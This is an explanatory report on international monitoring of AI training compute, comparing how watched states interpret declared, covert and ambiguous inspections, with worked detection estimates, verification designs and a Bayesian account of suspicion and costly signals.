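# Announced and Covert Monitoring of AI Training Compute: How Watched States Interpret It

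## Declared, covert and ambiguous monitoring, and what counts as misreading it

Compute monitoring means observing the chips, electricity and data centres that developers use to train artificial intelligence (AI), to learn who is training what and on what scale. Researchers have proposed that states agree on limits to the most advanced AI, and some would have an international monitoring body collect and check information about the computing behind it. The watched state is the one whose chips, data centres or training runs are observed. It will form a view of the observers' aims, and that view may be wrong. It might be wrong less often if the observers announce themselves and keep to a routine than if they hide or leave their role unclear. What the watched state believes about the observers is a separate question from whether they can find out what they want to know.

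### Why anyone can watch training at all

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, which computers adjust repeatedly as they process examples. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. FLOP/s measures the speed of the hardware, in operations per second. A training run is one continuous effort to train a model on a set of chips.

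Most numerical limits in proposed agreements use one of these two measures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a threshold. The strictest would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor them from 10²² upwards. Another sets its threshold at 10²⁵, and two more would prohibit runs only above 10²⁷ but require a licence from 10²⁵. The loosest ban therefore allows runs a thousand times larger than the strictest does. This range reflects how rough a proxy total compute is for danger. As algorithms improve, the same capability takes less compute, so any threshold would have to come down over time.

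Training runs of this size leave traces because they need so many chips and so much power. If one H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, roughly 40% of its peak speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take one chip about 800 years, or 10,000 chips 29 days. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need a million chips to finish in the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts (MW), so at that rate the million-chip run would need about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor.

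The power a data centre uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment reveals the site. A 10 MW facility fits into a building of some 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings that small have an array of cooling towers beside them. In the one open test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller sites in the sample. They warn that the 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis, and that a state that tries to conceal its chips might hide 10,000 or even 100,000 of them. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre container with no distinctive features.

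The choice of threshold matters a good deal. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes the same 29 days on just 1,000 chips drawing about 1 MW, well below what the satellite test could detect. A patient developer could reach even 10²⁵ at such a site in nine or ten months. A low threshold therefore pushes observers towards closer and more intrusive methods, which are the most likely to cause alarm.

Size is one reason to monitor compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds that inspectors can count chips and governments can withhold them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a count would have to start in only a few places.

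Monitoring still has gaps. Developers have already trained leading models across several data centres at once, and Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that doing so will reduce efficiency only slightly in future, so small sites would need monitoring as well as large ones. States may also build sites that they never declare. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls these sites "dark compute" and treats finding them as a critical challenge for any agreement. Photographs of a building also show very little about the computation inside. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computation today, but think five years of serious effort could change that.

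### Declared, covert and ambiguous

Declared monitoring is monitoring whose existence, methods, and schedule or rules the watching party has disclosed to the watched state in advance. An inspection that a treaty allows at a day's notice still counts as declared, because the watched state knows the rules, even if nobody at the data centre knows the date until the day before.

Covert monitoring is monitoring that the watching party hides from the watched state, such as a paid informant among the engineers or spying software on a data centre's network. Ambiguous monitoring falls between declared and covert monitoring. The watched state knows about it or suspects it, but is unsure who is behind it, how far it reaches or what it is for. An operation can move from one class to another. For example, spying software is covert until a technician finds it, and then becomes ambiguous unless its owner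 admits to it. This matters for counting errors, because a state can hold a false belief about an operation's purpose only once it knows of the operation or suspects it.

Whether a state consents to monitoring is separate from whether the monitoring is disclosed, and the watched state's beliefs depend on both. Harack and colleagues distinguish cooperative verification, in which a state they call the Prover tries to demonstrate that it is keeping an agreement while a Verifier examines the evidence, from unilateral verification, which needs no help from the state under observation. Unilateral verification relies on what arms-control negotiators call national technical means, such as the monitoring state's own satellites and signals interception. It can still be declared, since a government can announce that its satellites photograph foreign data centres. Cooperative verification can also be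 partly covert, for example when a visit that both sides agreed on has a hidden second task.

A watching party can separately announce that monitoring exists, how and when it takes place, and what it found. A government might admit to watching foreign data centres but refuse to say how, which leaves its monitoring ambiguous. It might publish a finding, such as that a rival has built an undeclared 50 MW site, but protect the source. A monitoring body could publish a handbook of its methods and keep its results confidential.

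These disclosures have different effects. A state that knows monitoring exists avoids the shock of discovering it but may still wonder about its purpose. If the state also knows the method, it can check whether the observers keep to it, which probably makes this the more valuable reassurance. If it sees the findings, it learns what others believe about its data centres and can correct mistakes, but it also learns how well the observers can see, which would help it if it wanted to cheat. For this reason, in the related case of government tests on AI models, Harack and colleagues recommend that a state keep some of its test material secret so that developers and other states cannot prepare for it.

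Announced monitoring can still leave questions open. In one scheme that computer scientists are discussing, described in a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a developer would notify its own government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out computing power would check for the notification before granting access to large amounts of it. Everyone would know that the system existed and when it applied. But the brief does not say who would see the resulting records or what else they might do with them, which a suspicious government would ask about first.

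Whether monitoring is covert depends on what the watched state knows, and a lack of publicity is weak evidence of covertness. For example, inspectors may send their report only to the watched government to protect a company's designs. A newspaper could fairly call that report secret, but the watched state has read it. Managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance, often calls for this sort of discretion. The reverse case, in which the public knows about monitoring but the watched state does not, hardly ever arises, since a government can read whatever the public can.

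### Two ways to be wrong

A watched state misreads monitoring when it holds a false belief about the monitoring's purpose or use. It may err by being too alarmed or too trusting.

Suppose a monitoring body asks for the layout of a data centre's power supply and cooling so that it can check a declared training run against the site's electricity use. The state's security service notes that the same drawings would show a saboteur where to strike, and concludes that someone is preparing an attack. This is a misreading, because the request was routine. Now suppose a technician installs a power meter under the same agreement, and the meter also copies network traffic for a foreign intelligence agency. If the state records the visit as a routine check, it has also misread the monitoring, this time by seeing no cause for alarm.

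Competent governments can make the second mistake. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the full structure of a leading-edge chip after it is made without destroying it, so it may be extremely difficult to prove that a monitoring mechanism inside the chip has no hidden function. They are more hopeful about simpler devices outside the chip, which both sides could inspect or build together.

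Lower suspicion is therefore an improvement only when the monitoring is harmless. In an invented example, 90 of 100 monitoring operations are harmless, 10 are espionage, and the watched state cannot tell which is which. If it suspects 60 of them at random, it can expect 54 false alarms and 4 missed espionage operations. If the watching parties then announce all 100 in the same reassuring words and the state suspects only 10, still at random, it can expect 9 false alarms and 9 missed espionage operations. Its total errors fall from 58 to 18, with 45 fewer false alarms but 5 more missed espionage operations. If a missed espionage operation does more than nine times the harm of a false alarm, the state is worse off. A fall in suspicion, taken alone, is thus a poor measure of success. An announcement that helps the state tell harmless operations from espionage can reduce both kinds of error.

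A government may understand an inspection perfectly well and still refuse it, so not every objection to monitoring is a misreading. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects resistance from actors who see verification as a risk to the security of their systems or as an intrusion into domestic affairs, and notes that even basic facts such as a site's location or computing capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. Collateral information is anything a monitor learns beyond the fact it was sent to check. Even an honest inspector picks it up, and a later government may use it in ways the inspector never intended. A state that worries about this has not misread anyone's present purpose. Explaining the inspection better will not help it much, but tighter limits on what inspectors see and keep might.

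The alarmed kind of misreading arises from what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety can look like a threat to another. Suppose state A fears that state B is secretly training a dangerous model, so it maps B's data centres. B cannot see A's motives. It sees a rival with a list of its most valuable buildings, so it moves some of its chips to places that are harder to find. A then suspects that B has something to hide and watches more closely, though neither state wanted a confrontation. The dilemma is most severe when a precaution looks the same from outside as preparation for an attack, as mapping data centres does. But it doesn't explain every case, because sometimes the state doing the mapping does intend to attack.

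### Why the evidence is indirect

No international body monitors training compute. The newest global AI organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, was founded in Shanghai in July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) refers to international cooperation and global governance, and RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from post-Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as common technical standards, interoperable systems and support for open-source software. Neither mentions monitoring compute. The organisation was still preparing for full operation in November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The United States and China have been discussing a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, but it was not yet operational in mid-November,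 according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Nobody can yet compare how watched governments interpret declared and covert inspections of training compute. The available material consists of engineering work on what monitors could detect, formal models of states that watch each other, comparative studies and experiments on surveillance in other settings, the history of overflights and weapons inspections, and the disputes of 2025 and 2026 over the tracking of AI chips.

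## What declared and covert monitoring of AI training would each reveal

Engineers and arms-control specialists have worked out in some detail what a monitor of training compute could observe, although nobody has built a complete system. Their studies show how much a monitor could learn beyond its official task, and so which suspicions a watched state could reasonably hold. They contain no evidence on how a government would react to such a system.

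### A declared training run, step by step

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers, and accept monitoring as a condition of proceeding. Neither would have to limit the size of its models. The agreement assumes that both states expect AI development to continue and would give up some secrecy to avoid surprises. A state that hoped to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one would have little reason to sign, and Daley does not claim that the conditions for such an agreement exist.

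The article sets no threshold, so suppose it is 10²⁵ FLOP and a laboratory plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 50,000 H100s at a site that holds 60,000. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the run would take 58 days.

The laboratory first declares the run to a technical secretariat that both states govern. If the declaration gives a place, a date and a size, the secretariat learns that a large run is about to start and can estimate when the laboratory will have a new model, which a commercial or military rival would like to know. The watched state knows what the declaration contains, because its own laboratory wrote it, but it cannot see who reads it after it is submitted.

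During the run, national law obliges the laboratory, and any cloud provider or operator of a large cluster, to keep tamper-evident records, which nobody can alter without leaving a sign. In one method that Harack and colleagues explain, a computer converts each piece of data, such as the training code or a copy of the model, into a short string called a cryptographic commitment. The string does not reveal the data, but if the laboratory later produces the data, a checker can confirm that it matches the string, so the laboratory cannot substitute a more innocent version. Programs would check the data in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, and would release only their results. States would still have to inspect and watch the hardware that produces the strings.

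The secretariat receives a narrow extract of these records, enough to show how much work the chips did. Daley argues that even such totals can reveal a lot. A series of them may show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and the pattern of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst who combined these with satellite images, hiring and scientific publications might estimate when a new model is due, or how fast the state could mobilise its chips in a crisis. The watched state also has to consider what better analysis could reveal later, since a rival may keep the data for years.

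The watched state can keep a copy of everything its companies send, so it knows what the official channel carried. It has more reason to worry about hidden functions in the recording equipment. This equipment might include sensors that measure a chip's power draw and network taps that copy the data passing between chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND that is not yet formally peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that all parties use the same simple, openly published designs. The watched state could then scan the devices, take apart a random sample and physically limit how much data they can send out. Keeping the devices off the internet would also make it hard to send a command to many of them at once. Baker and colleagues expect these precautions to be difficult.

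Next, the secretariat compares the records with its inventory of chips, a method known as compute accounting. Over 58 days, the 60,000 chips in the example could work for about 83 million chip-hours, of which the declared run accounts for 69 million. The other 14 million would be enough for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold, so the secretariat has to ask what the spare 10,000 chips were doing. If it estimated chip use from electricity alone, with a possible error of 10%, it could miss 6,000 chips, which could perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same period, still above the threshold. For this reason, Baker and colleagues think observing chips from outside suits agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share.

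Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. One is an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a facility, which the agency compares with its own measurements to see whether any is missing. The AI equivalent would list a data centre's chips, processors, memory, networking and cooling equipment. The list would go only to the monitoring authority, and Krawec expects developers to cooperate more readily if it stays confidential. Krawec still rates the feasibility of this approach as low, because it requires a central body with the power to demand such lists.

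By combining inventories from many sites, the secretariat would see a country's whole stock of AI chips and where the bottlenecks are. The watched state knows what it submitted, and its officials can follow much of the analysis because both states govern the secretariat. But in Daley's design the secretariat also compares the records with "other monitoring", and those officials may not know where that information came from.

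If the figures are inconsistent, the secretariat asks for managed access. In the example, inspectors might visit the site to see whether the 10,000 chips are broken, idle or being used for something else. Baker and colleagues would start more gently, with a request for clarification. If the answer did not settle the matter, they would move on to focused investigations and narrowly applied intrusive checks, and then to temporary shutdowns of chips and partial penalties.

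A visit can expose far more than a record. To judge whether a run stayed within its declared size, a monitor might want to know how the chips are connected, what passes over the network and what the training program does. Daley points out that the visit could also reveal which buildings do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. The watched state's officials can accompany the inspectors throughout, as they have in nuclear arms control for decades. The state may have more trouble finding out why the inspectors came, because a secretariat tipped off by a foreign intelligence agency may be unwilling to admit it.

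Speed also matters, because a system that detects a forbidden run only after the laboratory has trained and copied the model gives no warning. Daley therefore wants checks during training and a rapid procedure for challenges. In the example, monthly reports would arrive in time, but quarterly reports might not. Nuclear reporting is often slower. According to Krawec, one of the main IAEA agreements requires states to report only once a year, though they may volunteer monthly or quarterly reports. More frequent reports on computing would also show a rival more of a laboratory's schedule. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that states negotiate the delay between an activity and its verification, since a delay may ease their security concerns.

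Daley proposes a property he calls filterability to address the worry about collateral information. The monitoring channel should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on, so that it doesn't have to rely on the inspectors' word. Daley considers it still conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a determined state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, which are far simpler than a whole treaty system. He also expects the trade-off between assurance and secrecy to persist, with improvements in one often causing problems for the other.

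### Checking what is declared and searching for what is not

Even a perfect record of declared runs would reveal nothing about undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into four subgoals, two for declared uses of computing and two for undeclared ones. They focus on large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

| Subgoal | What the monitor has to establish | A violation it should catch |
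|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The declared work took place as described | A laboratory declares weather research and trains a chatbot |
| 1.B | The work, if truthfully described, follows the rules | A laboratory openly declares a run that lacks a required approval |
| 2.A | Declared sites do no large undeclared work | A second run takes place on the spare 10,000 chips |
| 2.B | No large undeclared sites or scattered collections of chips exist | A state trains at a site missing from its declaration |

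A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. Perfect monitoring of the 60,000-chip site would be worth little if the same state could use another 60,000 chips elsewhere undetected.

Drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods that could each, in principle, serve all four subgoals. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two rely on the external taps and sensors already described. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Until researchers make substantial progress, it will probably be possible to get around the technical methods. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

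Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, offer a simpler design that they consider technically feasible today. Each state would report the data centres that house its AI chips, count the chips and keep a registry of their owners and locations. Inspectors would visit and check that a random sample of the registered chips was there. If visits were too infrequent to stop someone moving chips between them, cameras and controls at the perimeter could guard the chips. The main obstacle is political, because states would have to let the inspectors in.

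Random sampling limits how much of the building inspectors need to see, though they need to see more of it to catch smaller violations. If 10,000 of the 60,000 chips were missing, a check of 20 randomly chosen serial numbers would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 600 were missing, the same check would have about an 18% chance, and inspectors would need to look for some 300 chips to reach 95%. A chip could instead report its own approximate location by timing signals to servers around the world, so inspectors would not have to visit. Scher and Thiergart estimate that secure versions of this are at least two years away, since a thief who extracted a chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

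Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips rather than search for buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which are likely to hold AI chips, and distant sites can increasingly work as one. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Millions of older chips are harder to account for, because nobody has tracked them centrally. The design relies mostly on lists, visits and cameras, but to find undisclosed sites it would also use national intelligence, including human sources, analysis of power grids and cyber operations.

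### Declared sites as military targets

A hostile state could use a registry of data centres to plan an attack, because it would list their locations. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this danger but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite a similar risk. States could also deter attacks on data centres or shield the buildings. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of what a state owns less sensitive than declarations of what it does with its chips. The latter would contain models and algorithms that a competitor could use immediately, so they would have states share these declarations only through technology that protects the contents.

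The precedent shows that rivals can accept the risk under some conditions, but it is less clear whether those conditions hold for AI. Each superpower could answer an attack on its bases with nuclear weapons, whereas a state that lost a few data centres might struggle to find a credible response. The paper covers the question in a few sentences and does not discuss this difference.

The danger a declaration adds depends on what the rival already knows. Satellites can probably find a very large data centre, so declaring it reveals little about its location. Declaring a site of 1,000 chips could reveal more, because its address might otherwise stay unknown. Fear of targeting is therefore a weaker reason to refuse a registry of only the largest sites than one that includes small sites. It is also a stronger reason to withhold floor plans and details of the power supply, which satellites cannot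 provide, than to withhold a large site's location.

Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that inspectors can visit one without seeing the other. They also propose research into data centres built in containers, which militaries could move to undisclosed places while monitoring continued. If this worked, a monitor could check what the chips were doing without knowing exactly where they were, and a list of targets would be less useful to an attacker. Nobody has yet shown that this is practical.

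### What states could find without cooperation

Harack and colleagues expect a state's satellites and intelligence services to reveal the broad outline of a rival's investment in computing and power, and to help check whether the rival's declarations are correct and complete. They doubt that even capable hackers could gain reliable, continuous access to the details of every computation in the rival's data centres. National technical means are therefore better at finding a site than at establishing what its chips are doing.

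Trade and company records help to show who owns AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some unknown. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, however. Epoch used permits, company documents and satellite images to look for the facilities that house the chips, and identified those holding only 15% of all the chips. It looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search should find more.

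Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the remaining chips too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They take this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. But if those chips were all as fast as an H100 and worked together, they could reach the threshold of the loosest proposed ban within a month. A cluster that size would draw so much power, though, that other methods would have a good chance of finding it. Ownership records are most useful for narrowing the search.

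Satellites' detection limit of about 10,000 H100s depends on spotting cooling towers, which serve 43% of US commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres but only 3% of smaller ones. A site of 1,000 chips typically uses air-cooled machines like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, so there is no cooling tower to spot. Aircraft can take sharper pictures from better angles, but they too can photograph only the outside of the building, and they must either have access to the watched state's airspace or enter it covertly.

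Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about searching for buildings. They think it may work if the sites of concern hold more than 50,000 chips, five times the size in the satellite test, but even then they would trust chip tracking more. Their estimate assumes a state willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion, while nobody was trying to hide the sites in the test, which may explain much of the gap. Both figures come from open research. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but outsiders have no good way to know.

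Electricity records are another clue, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night while most commercial buildings do not. A steady load of 10 MW stands out in a utility's records but does not identify an AI site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines can look much the same. At 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 chips, a data centre resembles millions of ordinary business customers in the United States alone. An investigator also needs the utility's cooperation, which a foreign rival would rarely get. Power data is most useful combined with images, since a building that looks ordinary may use a surprising amount of electricity.

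Intercepted communications are of limited use because the heaviest traffic during training passes between chips inside the site, and the data that enters or leaves is modest and irregular. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions must be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a site but cannot be used to search a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the smallest site that either method could detect.

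People can reveal things that instruments cannot detect, including what a training run is for. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out builders, maintenance staff and suppliers, who might also notice something wrong. Any of these people could become a whistleblower or be recruited by a foreign agency. But a state could confine a violation to a small, carefully vetted group, and large projects may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. No one can give a minimum detectable size for this method, because it depends on whether someone decides to talk.

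### Which methods leave traces

Monitoring methods differ greatly in the evidence they leave for a watched state to find. A satellite leaves nothing at the site. The watched state may be able to predict when it will pass, but cannot tell which building the operator photographed or what the analysts concluded. Reading trade statistics, permits and company reports leaves no trace either. But an agency that wants a utility's private records must recruit an employee, who may confess, or break into a computer system, which may log the intrusion. A search can also uncover spying software on a data centre's network, a sensor near its fence or a tracker hidden in a shipment of chips.

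The covert methods that leave the fewest traces also reveal the least about the computation. A foreign government using only covert sources to learn what a laboratory is training will probably need an informant or access to the laboratory's network. If the watched state discovers either, it learns that someone was inside one of its most valuable sites but has little indication of why. Software that measures the size of a training run may look much like software placed there to steal the model or damage the chips. Declared monitoring provides the same information through a channel that the watched state can inspect, so anything the state discovers there is less likely to shock it.

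Information can be collected openly without the watched state's consent. The IAEA gathers news reports, scientific papers and social media posts about nuclear activity in a database updated twice a day. Krawec rates a public version for AI as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without permission from any state or company. A government could read the entries about itself and dispute those it thought wrong. It would have to guess far less than it would about a secret file, though the database could contain only information that was already public.

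### Why covert collection would continue

A declared system would reduce the need for espionage in some places, but none of the designs eliminates it. The main reason is subgoal 2.B. A state that deliberately leaves a site out of its declaration will not lead inspectors there, so someone else has to look for it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the search for hidden sites would be necessary only when an agreement began. Each side would probably still want to check that the tracking worked, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement.

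A monitoring body could not easily take over this search. Baker and colleagues note that giving an international agency the authority to spy would expose states to new risks, while national espionage already exists. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Countries with weak intelligence services might rely on the rivalry between stronger ones, trusting Washington and Beijing to expose each other's cheating. The formal rules of the nuclear system leave room for states to report on each other. Krawec describes three streams of information that the IAEA compares: what states report about themselves, what its inspectors collect, and other material, including what states volunteer about each other. The study recommends a similar overlap for AI.

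An agreement also could not control everything that governments do with the results. Daley observes that safeguards on cooperative monitoring cannot limit what national intelligence agencies infer from other sources. A registry might make their work easier, because an agency that knows which sites are declared can concentrate on the rest. It might also make that work less alarming. If declared records showed what the known chips were doing, governments would have less reason to plant software or recruit staff at those sites, and could put more effort into satellites and trade records. This benefit is only a possibility, because governments would still have other motives for spying on a leading laboratory, such as stealing its models.

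The watched state would have to interpret declared and covert monitoring at the same time, and would sometimes struggle to tell them apart. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers might publish some technical details and keep others confidential, so that a cheat has to fear methods it does not know about. That could strengthen deterrence, but it would also make some of the declared monitoring ambiguous. A government that found an unfamiliar device in a data centre might not know whether it belonged to the inspectors or to a foreign agency. The parties could avoid that confusion by listing every permitted device and keeping only the tests secret, so that the state could treat any unlisted device as unauthorised. The list would not help, however, when inspectors asked a question that seemed to be based on information from spies.

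## How a watched state infers the purpose of monitoring

A government that finds an unfamiliar sensor in one of its data centres can examine the sensor, but it has to infer the motives of whoever put it there from what they did. However friendly or sinister an act looks, it should change the government's opinion only if harmless and hostile monitors would perform it at different rates.

### Finds, visits and limits

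Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes this inference exact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the watched state starts with a suspicion of 0.2. Suspicion here is the state's probability that the monitor is hostile, meaning that it wants the information for theft, sabotage or planning an attack. Hostile monitors plant more covert devices, so the state would find one with probability 0.6 if the monitor is hostile and 0.1 if it is harmless.

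In 100 hypothetical cases of this kind, the monitor is hostile in 20, and the state finds a device in 12 of those. The monitor is harmless in the other 80, and the state finds a device in 8 of those. Of the 20 finds, 12 involve a hostile monitor, so finding a device raises suspicion to 0.6. Of the 80 cases without a find, 8 involve a hostile monitor, so finding nothing lowers suspicion to 0.1.

The state still puts the chance that the monitor is hostile at 20% after a scheduled visit, because harmless and hostile monitors alike would send inspectors on the day. Suppose the state then asks the monitor to accept a limit on data use, such as deleting all site plans after each check. If 90% of harmless monitors would accept but only 30% of hostile ones would, acceptance lowers the state's estimate to about 8%.

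| What the state observes | Probability if hostile | Probability if harmless | Suspicion, starting at 0.2 | Suspicion, starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A covert device | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| No covert device | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| A scheduled visit | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| The monitor accepts a limit | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| The monitor refuses a limit | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

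A routine announcement therefore prevents sudden alarm but does not by itself reassure the watched state. On average, it leaves suspicion slightly higher than secrecy does. If a harmless monitor works covertly, the state finds nothing nine times in ten, and its suspicion drops to 0.1. One time in ten it finds a device, and its suspicion jumps to 0.6. The average is 0.15, compared with 0.2 after a declared visit.

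The average matters less if the state takes drastic action, such as moving its chips to hidden sites, once its suspicion passes some level. If that level is 0.5, the declared visit never triggers the action, but the harmless covert monitor triggers it one time in ten. A harmless monitor that hid devices in ten countries would have about a 65% chance of provoking at least one country.

A state whose suspicion starts at 0.7 is already past that level, and a scheduled visit does nothing to bring it back down. Even a search that finds no device leaves its suspicion at 0.51. Only the accepted limit brings it below 0.5, and reaching 0.08 would take three separate concessions of that strength. Routine visits are therefore most useful between states that already partly trust each other.

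The state can also trust a hostile monitor too much, which benefits the monitor. The state's average suspicion of a hostile monitor stays at 0.2 under declared visits, compared with 0.4 under covert monitoring, where the state often finds the devices and becomes more suspicious as a result.

Declaration can do more if it changes what harmless monitors do. Suppose harmless monitors keep to an agreed list of permitted devices, so that the chance of the state finding an unlisted device left by one falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A find would then raise the state's suspicion from 0.2 to 0.94. The state would be more suspicious after a find than it would have been without the list, but it would usually be right, and harmless monitors would cause false alarms a tenth as often.

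### Signals that a hostile monitor would rather not send

The limit on data use reassures because a hostile monitor gives up more by accepting it than a harmless one does, which makes accepting it what political scientists call a costly signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to send such a signal. They can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by putting themselves in a position where their own public would punish them for breaking their word.

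High spending alone is a poor signal that monitoring is harmless, because a government planning sabotage might think floor plans of every large data centre were worth a billion dollars in inspections. A credible signal has to hinder hostile use in particular. Deleting the floor plans after an inspection does this, since a saboteur would still need them, while an honest inspector who has finished the check loses little.

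Tying hands has a different weakness here, because the public cannot punish a violation it does not know about. A watching government could pass a law that forbids its officials to share inspection data with its intelligence agencies, but an agency might still take the data secretly. The law would be a better signal if the watched state could audit where the data went, which is the purpose of the filterability that Daley proposes.

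Governments can also bind themselves through an international body. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes commitments and costly signals as two of the main ways such bodies may influence what states do. A government could let a monitoring body hold the data and keep no copy itself, which a hostile government would probably avoid doing.

Scholars disagree about how far signals can overcome fear. Offensive realists argue that states have to assume the worst about each other, so even two harmless states will become rivals. Others reply that a harmless state should always be able to find a signal that is risky enough to be believed but not too risky to send. In the standard model of this process, by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, reassurance works when trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

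The invented example shows why the limit that the watched state demands must be neither too lenient nor too harsh. Suppose the state demands a much harsher limit, which only 30% of harmless monitors and 2% of hostile ones would accept. Acceptance would lower the state's estimate of the probability that the monitor is hostile from 0.2 to below 0.02. But 70% of harmless monitors would refuse, and each refusal would raise that estimate to 0.26.

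Laboratory experiments give the general logic some support. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model and found strong evidence that signals change behaviour in the direction the model predicts. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair and tested all four. Each could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, and one kind, reducible costs, could do so even when the cost was low. The sender pays reducible costs at the start and can partly recover them by keeping its word, as with a deposit. A watching state might therefore gain some credibility by posting a bond that it would forfeit for misusing inspection data. But a government judging a foreign inspector lacks the precise knowledge of rules and payoffs that participants in an experiment have.

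### When the state has to guess the rates

The worked example assumes that the watched state knows how often harmless and hostile monitors plant devices or accept limits. The state has no record from which to learn this, so it must guess, and the result depends heavily on the guess. If officials think that harmless monitors would leave a device for them to find with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, finding one raises the probability that the monitor is hostile only to 0.33. If they think harmless monitors would do so with probability 0.01, the same device raises it to 0.94. Two departments could therefore agree on every technical detail of a sensor and still disagree about whether to expel the inspectors, because they started from different guesses.

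The state must also guess how good its own searches are. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on uncertainty between AI rivals, cites the hacking operation Volt Typhoon, which went undetected inside critical American infrastructure for years. If the state's chances of finding a device were a tenth of those in the example, 0.06 and 0.01, finding one would still raise its suspicion to 0.6. But finding nothing would offer little reassurance, lowering suspicion only from 0.2 to 0.19.

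Officials fill these gaps with what they already believe. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, drew on psychology and diplomatic history to argue that decision-makers fit new information into their existing picture of another state. They do this more the more ambiguous the information is and the more confident they are in that picture. In one experiment he cites, people took longer to recognise playing cards with the wrong colours, such as a red spade, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards.

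Prior belief affects the calculation twice. A government that already distrusts the monitor starts with more suspicion, and it may also believe that a clever enemy would accept any limit to deceive it. If it thinks hostile monitors would accept as often as harmless ones, acceptance is no evidence either way, and suspicion stays at 0.7 instead of falling to 0.44. Jervis does not consider this irrational, because nobody could make sense of the world by revising a theory after every awkward fact, and governments do have to allow for deception. But he thinks they more often hold on to a view too long than give it up too soon.

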